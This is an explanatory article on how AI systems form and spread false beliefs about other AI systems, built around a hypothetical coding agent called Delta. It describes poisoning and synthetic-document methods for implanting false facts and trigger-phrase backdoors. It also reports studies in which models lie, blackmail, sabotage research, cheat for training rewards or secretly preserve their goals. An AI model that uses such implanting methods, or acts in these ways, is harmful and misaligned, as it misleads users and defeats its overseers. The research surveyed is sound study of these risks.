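# How AI systems form and spread false beliefs about other AI systems

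## What it means for one AI system to be wrong about another

AI systems sometimes make false claims about which other AI systems exist, which company built them, what they can do and whether their work deserves trust. A system that accepts a false claim may act on it. A chatbot may deny that a rival product exists because the product came out after the chatbot's training ended. A program that assigns work may pass over a capable system because of an inaccurate report. Such mistakes do more harm as companies run AI systems in groups, where one system assigns work to another, checks it and reports the results to the rest.

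### The basic terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Its training text stops at a date called the training cutoff, so a model with a March cutoff learns little or nothing in training about a system released that June.

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and often a memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) highlights that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, act and directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to. An agent's peer is another agent that it works with, competes with or hears about.

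An agent can draw only on its training and its context, which is the text the model reads as it produces its next words. The user's request is a small part of that text. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), a guide for users of its coding agent, lists other parts, including the system prompt, stored memory and several kinds of instruction file. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, often giving the model a name and a role. Stored memory is text that outlasts the conversation. Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services* describes a version in which the model creates, reads, updates and deletes files in a directory outside the context, and later conversations can use those files. Anthropic's coding agent now saves memories of this kind automatically, so a wrong note about another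 agent can survive long after the exchange that prompted it.

### The Delta example

Suppose a software company runs three agents. One, called Delta, writes code, runs the tests and reports the results. A coordinator assigns tasks, and a reviewer reads finished work. A false claim spreads that Delta reports passes for tests it never ran. The company's execution logs show a real run for every result Delta has reported. If the coordinator believes the claim, it may rerun all of Delta's tests or give the work to a worse agent.

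### When a claim counts as a belief

A false belief is an untrue claim that a system consistently asserts or acts on. To find out whether the coordinator has one about Delta, an engineer can ask it about Delta in differently worded questions and see whether the answer stays the same. The engineer can also check whether it reruns Delta's tests more often than other agents', and then compare the claim with the logs to see whether it is true. Calling this a belief does not imply that the system has inner experience. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the word in much the same way, saying that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does.

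*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for identifying a model's beliefs through questioning. The researchers ask the model about a fact three times, with nothing in the prompt that rewards a false answer. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions about related details. They count consistent answers as the model's belief and record "no belief" if the answers conflict or the model lacks the knowledge. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

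For the acting half, the best evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet on it. One field comes close to Delta's situation. The cases were transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, with AI models as the players, and the model under test had to judge whether a particular player was secretly the werewolf. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one number, *z*, the model's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed

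logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In words, the stronger the belief, the likelier the matching action, while α and β allow each prompt its own threshold and sharpness.

A single number, *z*, predicted the most capable models' answers, which it could not do if those answers had no common source. When *z* was inferred from some of a model's answers, it put the remaining ones in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The results were much weaker for small models. Asking a top model directly for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. An engineer whose coordinator is a strong model can therefore learn a good deal by asking it how likely it is that Delta made up a result. If the coordinator is a weak model, it is safer to watch which agents it gives work to.

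Two copies of the same model may disagree. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and give a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. A note about Delta in one copy's memory could widen the gap. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that a user talks to a thread of conversation and memory, not to the abstract model. So the report "The model thinks Delta cheats" is incomplete unless it includes the context that the copy had.

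A belief in this sense doesn't have to be firm, either. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested sixteen models on five elementary facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Moon landings happened. In some conversations, models abandoned or suspended belief in these facts under social pressure or general scepticism, with no specific evidence against them, though some newer models held out longer. A coordinator's good opinion of Delta has far less support than arithmetic does.

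Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to real belief. Ren and colleagues think that consistent answers, together with evidence that models store facts internally and use them across prompts, make belief a proper object of study. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI systems can say false things but cannot lie, because lying requires knowledge of the truth and they are purely formal processes without it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find no consensus. They take four conditions from earlier philosophical work: a belief-like internal state should be accurate where one would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other states, appear across subjects and guide output. They object that a state could meet all four and still be mere acceptance, as when a barrister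 proceeds on a client's story without being convinced of it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes, and they think only behaviour across many settings can distinguish the two. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" leaves the question open. Delta loses the work either way, but the distinction would matter to anyone trying to correct the error, because evidence should change a belief but might not change an acceptance unless the stakes also changed.

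### Five kinds of claim about a peer

Claims about a peer differ in what it takes to check them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "There is no agent called Delta." | A release record from its developer, or a reply from the running system |
| Identity | "Delta is an older model under a new name." | The developer's records, plus an authenticated identifier on the running agent |
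| Capability | "Delta cannot test database code." | Trials on that task, with the right tools and a clear instruction |
| Disposition | "Delta invents test results." | How often it does so, over many runs in varied conditions |
| Past conduct | "Delta invented Tuesday's results." | The execution log for Tuesday |

An AI system can't confirm a peer's identity just by asking it, because models can be wrong even about themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes models that were easily persuaded they were Anthropic's Claude. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Traceable identity would let the coordinator confirm that it is dealing with Delta, and an audit trail would show what Delta did.

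Capability and disposition are easy to confuse. One success shows that Delta can do a task, but one failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since Delta may have lacked a tool or misread the request. A disposition is a tendency under particular conditions and can vary greatly with them, so a single exchange can't show how often a system behaves a certain way. Ren and colleagues gave models prompts that put honesty in conflict with another goal, and counted how often the models contradicted what they had said when asked neutrally. Among ten models available in early 2025, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

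The charge that Delta invents results is a claim about its disposition, but it probably began as a claim that Delta invented Tuesday's results. Someone with Tuesday's log can refute the original claim in a minute. The general claim is harder to refute because thousands of honest reports rule out a habit but cannot prove that Delta would never invent results under some pressure it has not yet faced.

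### Lies, guesses and roles

An agent can say something false about Delta without believing it. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to take as true. If the reviewer has read the clean logs and still tells the coordinator that Delta cheats, the reviewer is lying, though the coordinator may come to believe the claim sincerely. One way to check for a lie is to remove the incentive to lie and ask again. When Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its own account of whether it had lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases.

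Inconsistent answers show that a system is guessing. A coordinator with no information about Delta may call it reliable in one conversation and unreliable in the next, which Ren and colleagues would score as no belief. But if the coordinator saves its guess to memory and assigns work based on it, the guess has become a belief under the behavioural definition.

It is hard to tell whether an AI system has a false belief about another when it is playing a role. A system prompt might tell the coordinator to play a suspicious manager who thinks Delta is a fraud. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. With a system prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. The researchers also read the model's internal activity with probes, which are small classifiers trained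 to distinguish statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false. The probes showed little change. Even after further training on 300 in-character answers per figure, the model stood by the character's outdated claims only 14.2% of the time when challenged.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found a prompt that seemed to do more than assign a role. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and under ordinary questioning they had great trouble getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. On the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned persona once told that it could stop role-playing, and Smith and colleagues doubt that all the falsehoods MASK labels as lies really are lies. They suggest that plausibility may explain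 the difference between the two cases. If so, the coordinator may really believe that Delta invents test results, because that claim is plausible, much closer to "You are Qwen" than to "You are Darwin". A sensible check is to tell the coordinator that the role is over and see whether it still avoids giving Delta work.

### Three routes to the same false belief

The coordinator could come to accept the claim through its training text, but only if people were writing about Delta before the training cutoff. Suppose a few programmers had complained online that Delta fakes its tests, and others had repeated it. The coordinator would learn the claim along with everything else in the text, and might accept it even if it doubted the source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a Llama model that rated many invented training documents as machine-made and still adopted their claims.

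The coordinator could also misread its own encounter with Delta. Delta reports that 212 tests passed. The coordinator reruns them on a machine with an older version of a software library, sees nine fail, and concludes that Delta made the numbers up. It saves the note "Delta fabricates results." The coordinator starts its next conversation with that note but no record of the library mismatch that would have explained the failures.

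Finally, the reviewer could tell the coordinator, which has seen nothing itself and has only the reviewer's message in its context. A report about an absent third party is gossip, whether true or false, and agents can use it to decide whom to help.

The route by which a false belief reaches a system affects whether the system can say where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and found that when it went along with one, it almost always said where the fact had come from. Versions they trained on 10,000 invented documents about a single fact asserted it as their own knowledge. A coordinator that got a claim about Delta from the reviewer may well say so, and an engineer can then ask the reviewer for the logs. If the claim came from the training text, there may be no source to name. A saved note falls between the two, since it preserves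 only what the coordinator wrote down about the source.

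## How claims about AI systems pass from training text into a model

The online complaint about Delta would reach a new model in stages. Programmers quote the first post, a newsletter summarises it, and a blogger puts Delta on a list of agents to avoid. Months later, a company collects these pages, among many others, to train a model. When a customer uses that model as a coordinator and asks it which agent should write some code, its answer may include the claim about Delta or only show a preference for another agent.

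### Why repetition counts for more than truth

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model goes through its text adjusting itself so that each next word becomes more probable. It tries to reduce a quantity called the loss,

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*wₜ* | *w*₁ … *wₜ*₋₁),

where *wₜ* is the word at position *t* and *p* is the probability the model gave that word after seeing the ones before it. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Whether a sentence is true doesn't enter the formula.

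A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose the words "Delta's test results are" occur *n* times in the training text, followed *k* times by "invented" and otherwise by "real". If the model gives "invented" the probability *p*, its loss on those words is

−*k* log *p* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *k*/*n*. With 90 repetitions of the rumour and 10 corrections, the best prediction is "invented" with probability 0.9, even if the ten corrections came from the only people who had read the logs.

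Whether a claim is true does affect training indirectly, because true statements tend to agree with one another. A model can therefore predict text better if it learns which kinds of page agree with the rest. It can also learn to expect invented claims on a gossipy forum and real ones in an engineering report. But both require plenty of other text about the subject, which may not exist for an agent like Delta.

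### Learning from descriptions alone

A claim that a model has seen in training only becomes dangerous when it affects the model's answers to new questions. An early experiment on this used claims about AI systems. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. Pangolin, for example, answered in German, and Aardvark replied to the name of a country with that country's international calling code. The researchers finetuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, which means they trained it further on a smaller body of text. This text described the chatbots but included no examples of their answers. The researchers then gave the model a question and a chatbot's name, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would.

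Berglund and colleagues first finetuned a model on 300 copies of each one-sentence description of an AI agent, in some runs going through them five times. The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they instead used 300 rewordings of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%, which is still low, but the model had never seen examples of the behaviour. Its best score was 9% when it had to combine facts from two separate documents. Repetition therefore helped when the wording varied. A press release copied by a hundred websites may teach a model less about an agent than a hundred people complaining about it in their own words.

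Models recalled a chatbot's description much more easily than they acted on it. Even the smallest models Berglund and colleagues tested could learn to say what a chatbot did, while larger models were better at behaving that way themselves. A coordinator choosing between agents mainly needs to recall what Delta is supposed to be like, since it never has to imitate Delta.

Recall could work in one direction but not the other, though. A model finetuned on a sentence saying that a man was mayor of a town in 2014 did not become more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor had been. These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and newer ones may do better, but an engineer checking a coordinator for false beliefs should still test both directions by asking "What is Delta known for?" and "Which agent invents test results?"

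### How deeply an implanted claim is held

Researchers have since turned learning from descriptions into a standard method called synthetic document finetuning. They choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and finetune another model on them. They therefore know exactly which false claim the training text contained, which nobody can know for ordinary web text.

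*Believe It or Not* applied it to 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the team wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true, including background and consequences. A language model generated types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), then ideas for individual documents, then wrote and revised them. The team then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens (word fragments) each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $16 to $80, depending on the model that wrote them.

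The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so nothing in its training data contradicted them. Others contradicted recent news or a technical detail. The most absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

The team tested whether Llama had done more than memorise sentences by giving it tasks that depended on a false fact without asking about it directly. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F generally used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Models also used false facts supplied in system prompts written by Claude, but abandoned them when challenged. Beliefs learned in training mostly persisted, even after four rounds of argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions.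 Telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false weakened them only slightly. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, none of four ways of making the model think for longer reliably weakened the beliefs.

The absurd claims were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes of internal activity showed a similar difference. In a smaller Llama model with 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths, a probe trained to detect the falsehoods caught most of them, but missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier news. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training predicted fairly well how successfully the training would implant it (*r*² near 0.6 on most measures).

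None of the 24 facts concerned the reliability of an AI agent. "Delta invents test results" still seems to be one of the easier claims to instill in a model, since it breaks no law of nature and training text usually contains little that contradicts it. If the coordinator absorbs it the way models absorbed the plausible facts, telling the coordinator to think harder about Delta would probably not help.

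Later work has found the same contrast with prompts. Sutradhar and Roger tried an intermediate method, training a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts so that it would treat whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt as true. This worked better than telling the original model the fact, but in longer conversations the model abandoned the fact more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact did. A coordinator should therefore be easier to argue out of a rumour in its prompt than out of the same rumour in its training text.

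An implanted claim can also change a model's other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that in a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but so did unrelated beliefs that should not have changed. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones did not always shift. A claim about Delta might therefore harm the reputation of similar agents or, in a less precise model, of agents that have nothing in common with it.

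### How much text it takes, and from whom

*Believe It or Not* found that models usually formed false beliefs after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Fewer documents could be enough for plausible claims if the model trained on them more times. This is consistent with Berglund and colleagues' failure with copied sentences, because the model was repeating a couple of thousand varied documents rather than a single sentence.

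With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, the team compared paraphrases of a single description with documents from many different prompts. Models trained on either set did about equally well on direct questions, but those trained on the varied documents did much better on indirect tests, where they had to apply the fact. A coordinator trained on thousands of near-copies of one complaint about Delta might therefore repeat the complaint when asked but seldom act on it. Complaints spread across bug reports, reviews and discussions would be more likely to change how it assigns work.

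The source's apparent authority made almost no difference to how much the model believed the claim. The team tested this by rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, then invented ones, then none at all. Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered much more. Realism mattered little, although some early drafts still had placeholders like "[Name Here]" in them.

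This seems to conflict with a result from Berglund and colleagues, whose models learned to prefer a reliable source. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, further text with no named source showed which description was right. The model gave TechNews's description of the other 20 chatbots 92% of the time when TechNews had been right about three-quarters of the 40, and 98% of the time when it had always been right. This test only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable one were inconclusive.

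The difference is probably in the training text. GPT-3 could learn which outlet was more reliable because the two disagreed and the rest of the text showed which was right. In *Believe It or Not*, the synthetic documents all agreed, so the model had no such evidence about their reliability. Evidence is likely missing in the same way when every page about a little-known agent repeats the same complaint.

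When a prompt contains conflicting claims, their sources affect which one a model favors, but repetition can override that effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models with downloadable weights on contradictory information from invented sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim reversed that preference.

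Models are more likely to form false beliefs about AI systems that people seldom discuss. A famous model has thousands of varied pages about it, many of which contradict any given mistake. A small company's agent may have only a product page, copies of that page and a few complaints, and the training text contains nothing about an agent released after the cutoff. A model has to guess when it has too little text to learn from, and it can easily pick up a false claim that dominates the text because little contradicts it. Training on other subjects can also make the guesses sound more confident. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* found that training Qwen3-32B on one new fact made it more confident about facts it had not yet trained on, without making it more accurate about them.

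Much smaller amounts of text can plant a behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added malicious documents to the training text. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Adding 100 was not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

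Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The models learned no claim that they could state, apply or defend, so they acquired no belief by the definition used here, and the result does not show that 250 posts could ruin Delta's reputation. A trigger phrase is also easier to plant than a claim about a well-known system, because nothing else in the training text indicates what should follow the phrase, while the claim has to compete with everything else people have written about that system. An obscure agent's name may be closer to the trigger phrase in this respect, but the experiments did not test names or claims. In related experiments, further training on clean text slowly wore away the planted behaviour.

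### Text about AI can change the model's own conduct

The claims discussed so far were about things outside the model. But a model that learns from text about AI is itself an AI, so it can learn what AI systems do and then do the same.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what their text said about AI. One had ordinary web text. For another, the team removed the roughly 9% of pretraining data that came from pages mentioning AI or hostile non-human intelligences. Two more had the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly in one model's data and behaving well in the other's.

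The test was a set of 4,174 dilemmas, each with an aligned action (one in keeping with what the AI's developers intend) and a misaligned one. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

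| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much bigger effect than the bad ones, which had no effect on the held-out questions. The models still differed after post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to be helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to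 remove.

It is unclear whether the first set of results shows how the model behaves or what it believes about AI systems. A model fresh from pretraining has no settled character, and Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how it predicts an "AI assistant" will behave, which is close to an expectation about AI systems in general. But the model answered as the assistant, and nobody asked it whether another system could be trusted. A model could learn to behave well itself while expecting Delta to behave badly.

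Anthropic has used the same effect on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios. It concludes that the model's safety training had hardly covered tool use, so in such scenarios the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, probably in large part from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

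Researchers had a language model write stories about AIs that acted in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were plainly fiction and did not target blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them markedly lowered the rate of misconduct. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its behavior. Stories can change a model's behavior without claiming that any real AI behaves well, so checking training text for false statements would miss some of its effects on the model.

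Documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Anthropic describes a method in which two models train on different statements of intended behaviour, then go through identical finetuning, and can end up with different values.

The size of such effects in practice is less certain. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* cites 2026 work by Korbak and colleagues, which suggests that the effects of pretraining text about AI do not carry over far and are small compared with those of reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues saw gains that survived reinforcement learning, but they had chosen their documents carefully for the purpose, and ordinary web text about AI is more mixed.

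### A false claim about a named model

The experiments in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* come closest to implanting a false belief about a particular AI system. The team finetuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain view and that the view is mistaken. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly denies that lipoic acid helps a particular enzyme work. The team then asked the model what Qwen3 believes and what is true, using system prompts that said it was Qwen3, said it was Claude, or didn't mention its identity.

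The model learned the claim about Qwen3 whichever name the prompt gave it. When the prompt said "You are Claude", the model in effect held a belief about another AI. When the prompt said that it was Qwen3, the model also tended to make the mistake itself, though much less often if the mistake could harm a user. The initially false claim thus became partly true of the model that had learned it. When the team put a sample of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the odd view but did not adopt the view itself.

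The study also describes a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues, who trained a model on documents saying that Claude cheats to obtain its training rewards. The model cheated more as a result, and it cheated less after training on documents that said the opposite. In both cases, a claim about a named system changed the behavior of the model trained on it. Neither team measured whether that model would trust Qwen3 or Claude less as a partner.

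Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, did measure treatment, but they studied claims about people rather than AI systems. They trained four copies of Qwen3-32B on matching sets of about 12,000 documents describing how people use AI assistants. All four sets drew on the same 1,625 situations and differed only in the motive they gave to most users, such as helping others in one set and exploiting them in another. For example, a researcher surveying a field might want to make its findings accessible to the public in the first set and to mislead funders in the second.

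The copies then played a trust game. A model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. That amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. The copy that had read about exploitative users expected less back than the one that had read about helpful users, whether the other player was a person, an AI user or an AI agent. It also sent less to people and AI users, though the gap was smaller for AI agents. When the other player had a record of exploitative behaviour, it sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device. The money at stake was the same in both cases, so the copy's distrust depended on the other player making a choice.

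That copy was suspicious in ordinary work too. It treated 78% of harmless requests as ill-intentioned, while none of the other copies did so for more than 2%. A small amount of text was enough to change stated beliefs. When the exploitative documents made up 1% of the training tokens, the model endorsed their picture of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

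The models' actions did not always match their beliefs. The suspicious version of a second model, OLMo, sent less money but expected slightly more back. Before seeing any record of the other player, both Qwen copies, including the suspicious one, sent more than the original model did.

Kumar and colleagues also trained the same model on Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI. It became only slightly more suspicious of users, endorsing the exploitative picture 7.8% of the time, up from 6.7%. But after sending a stranger the full $10, it expected $7.52 back, down from $11.30. So training on documents about bad AIs can change how a model deals with others, but this stranger was a person, and the documents were about AIs in general.

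A model can learn a false claim about a named system from documents, and documents about a group can make a model trust the group's members less. A coordinator that had learned from its training text that Delta cheats would therefore probably give Delta less work. This is an inference from two separate results, since no published study appears to have implanted a false claim about a named model and then measured how that model is treated.

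### AI-written text returns to training

Kumar and colleagues describe a loop in which people use models, reports describe that use, and the reports help train the next models. Models now write some of the text about AI systems too. A public bug report in which one agent blames another can end up in a training set, just as a programmer's forum post can.

Researchers and developers deliberately train models on some AI-written text. Tice and colleagues used models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to write nearly 15 million documents about AI behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues had models write the stories that improved Claude. Developers also train models on the outputs of rivals' models, which can leave a model confused about its own name.

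People who deliberately use training text to teach a model something choose the message and can inspect the text, which can reveal problems. For a comparison, Kumar and colleagues asked a model to write accounts of bad luck that was nobody's fault. The model turned an instruction into a stock phrase, and "There was no one to blame", or some variant of it, appeared in 64% of the documents. The team noticed the phrase and removed it. A company collecting pages from the open web can't expect anyone to have removed such repetition first.

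Models' skill at rewording may be the bigger danger when a claim is false. Suppose an agent misreads a test log and writes in a public report that Delta invents results. Other models summarise the report for newsletters, answer questions about it and use it in lists of recommended tools. A hundred pages now make the same claim in different words, the kind of repetition that taught GPT-3 about Pangolin. A model trained on those pages has no easy way to tell that they all go back to one misread log. None of these experiments follows a claim through this whole process, so it is unknown how often this happens or how much a claim changes along the way.

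## What models get wrong about themselves and about other models

A model can learn the wrong name for itself from its training text, just as it can learn a rumour about Delta. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects early examples. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. Google's Bard told a user in Chinese that it came from the Chinese company Baidu, and repeated the claim when the user switched to English. Such mistakes are easy to count because every model has an official name to compare with its answer, but a model's beliefs about other models take more work to measure.

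### How often models give the wrong name

A sweep in August 2026 tested 190 models without a system prompt, so nothing in the context told them who they were. Each model answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" and "What company made you?", five times in each of eight languages, for a total of 320 answers per model. An answer counted as wrong if it gave a name from outside the model's official family, so a Claude model that named the wrong version of Claude would pass.

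About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, and about 8% of all answers were wrong. A minority of models made most of the mistakes. The median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers, or at most three in 320.

Earlier counts were lower. Li and colleagues found identity errors in 7 of 27 models in 2024, and a sweep in March 2026 found them in 38 of 102. The rise doesn't mean that models have become more confused, because the August sweep gave each model far more chances to slip. If a model gives a wrong name with probability *p* each time, its chance of doing so at least once in *n* answers is

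1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

A model that errs once in 200 answers on average has a 24% chance of making at least one error in 56 answers, the number each model gave in March, and an 80% chance in 320. The August sweep also used eight languages, up from two in March.

Most of the wrong names in August were ChatGPT or Claude. Some models were consistent in their errors. When Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, or either of two later versions gave a wrong name, it was a Claude name about 95 to 100% of the time. The instruction-following versions of the open model OLMo gave ChatGPT with similar consistency. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but these were spread over more than a dozen identities, and the most common accounted for less than half.

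Error rates also varied with the language of the question, and were lowest overall in English and highest in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in reply to another. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models made no errors in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish.

The sweep also included leading questions such as "Are you ChatGPT?" and "Are you Claude?", using ten real names but leaving out the model's own family. Three invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt, were added to detect models that agree with everything, since a yes to "Are you Solace?" can only come from a readiness to agree. Of the real names, Qwen was accepted by the most models, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama, though both are well known, so a readiness to agree can't explain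 all the yeses. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to make models misstate their identity, and found that the models naming another developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Why a model answers with a rival's name

The oldest explanation is ChatGPT's fame. For some time after its launch, most web text about AI assistants was about ChatGPT, so a model trained to predict that text would predict that an assistant's name was ChatGPT. As other assistants became famous, the most likely name came to depend on the context. This would explain why Claude's errors turn up in Chinese, since Chinese text about assistants is more likely to be about DeepSeek or Qwen. It explains Kimi less well, because Kimi presumably learned from much the same web text as its contemporaries but almost never picks ChatGPT.

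Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, better explains why Kimi calls itself Claude. If a developer trains its model on millions of Claude's answers, some of them will contain "I'm Claude", and the model will learn to say that too. Anthropic has publicly accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The accusation comes from a competitor, but Kimi's answers are what one would expect if it were true. Distillation is a much less natural explanation for Claude calling itself Qwen.

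Li and colleagues tried to rule out copying. They gave the confused models the same set of questions, counted how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and measured the distance between two models' counts as

*d* = √ Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the two models' figures for part of speech *i*. Two versions of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, whereas the confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the errors came from hallucination and not from reuse. Their test is reasonable evidence that a product isn't a rival's model under a new label. It can't exclude distillation, because a model that has learned from some of ChatGPT's answers, among much else, need not use nouns at ChatGPT's rate.

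Perceptron Mk1's scattered answers suggest that some models have no fixed identity. A model learns its name only if its developer trains it to identify itself, and Li and colleagues attribute identity confusion to finetuning that left this out. iFlytek seems to have added this training later, since Spark answered every identity question with the same correct introduction by the time Li and colleagues tested it. Qwen2.5 may have had this training mainly in Chinese. This is a guess, but it would explain why the model is never wrong in Chinese but often wrong in three other languages.

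Some companies that host models also add a hidden system prompt, which might give a model a false name or cover up a mistake it would otherwise make. The August sweep screened for this by sending only "hi" and checking the host's token count, since a count above about ten meant that the host had added text. It then compared hosts for two Claude models. Error rates were about the same through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's service and OpenRouter (a marketplace for models), so hidden prompts are an unlikely cause of Claude's errors. The rate through Google's service was significantly higher for Opus 4.8 but not for Sonnet 4.6, and the reason is unknown.

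No single cause explains all these cases. OLMo would be a good model for testing the first two, because its developers publish its training data. Anyone could count the documents in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT and check whether they are web pages or another model's answers.

### When a wrong name is a belief

By the definition used here, a wrong name is a false belief only if the model asserts it consistently or acts on it. Few of these models assert a wrong name consistently. When Kimi K2.5 gives a wrong name, it is nearly always "Claude", but it named another model in only 39% of its answers in March. Perceptron Mk1 is wrong nearly every time, but the name varies. The strongest case in March was DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which named another model in 77% of its answers.

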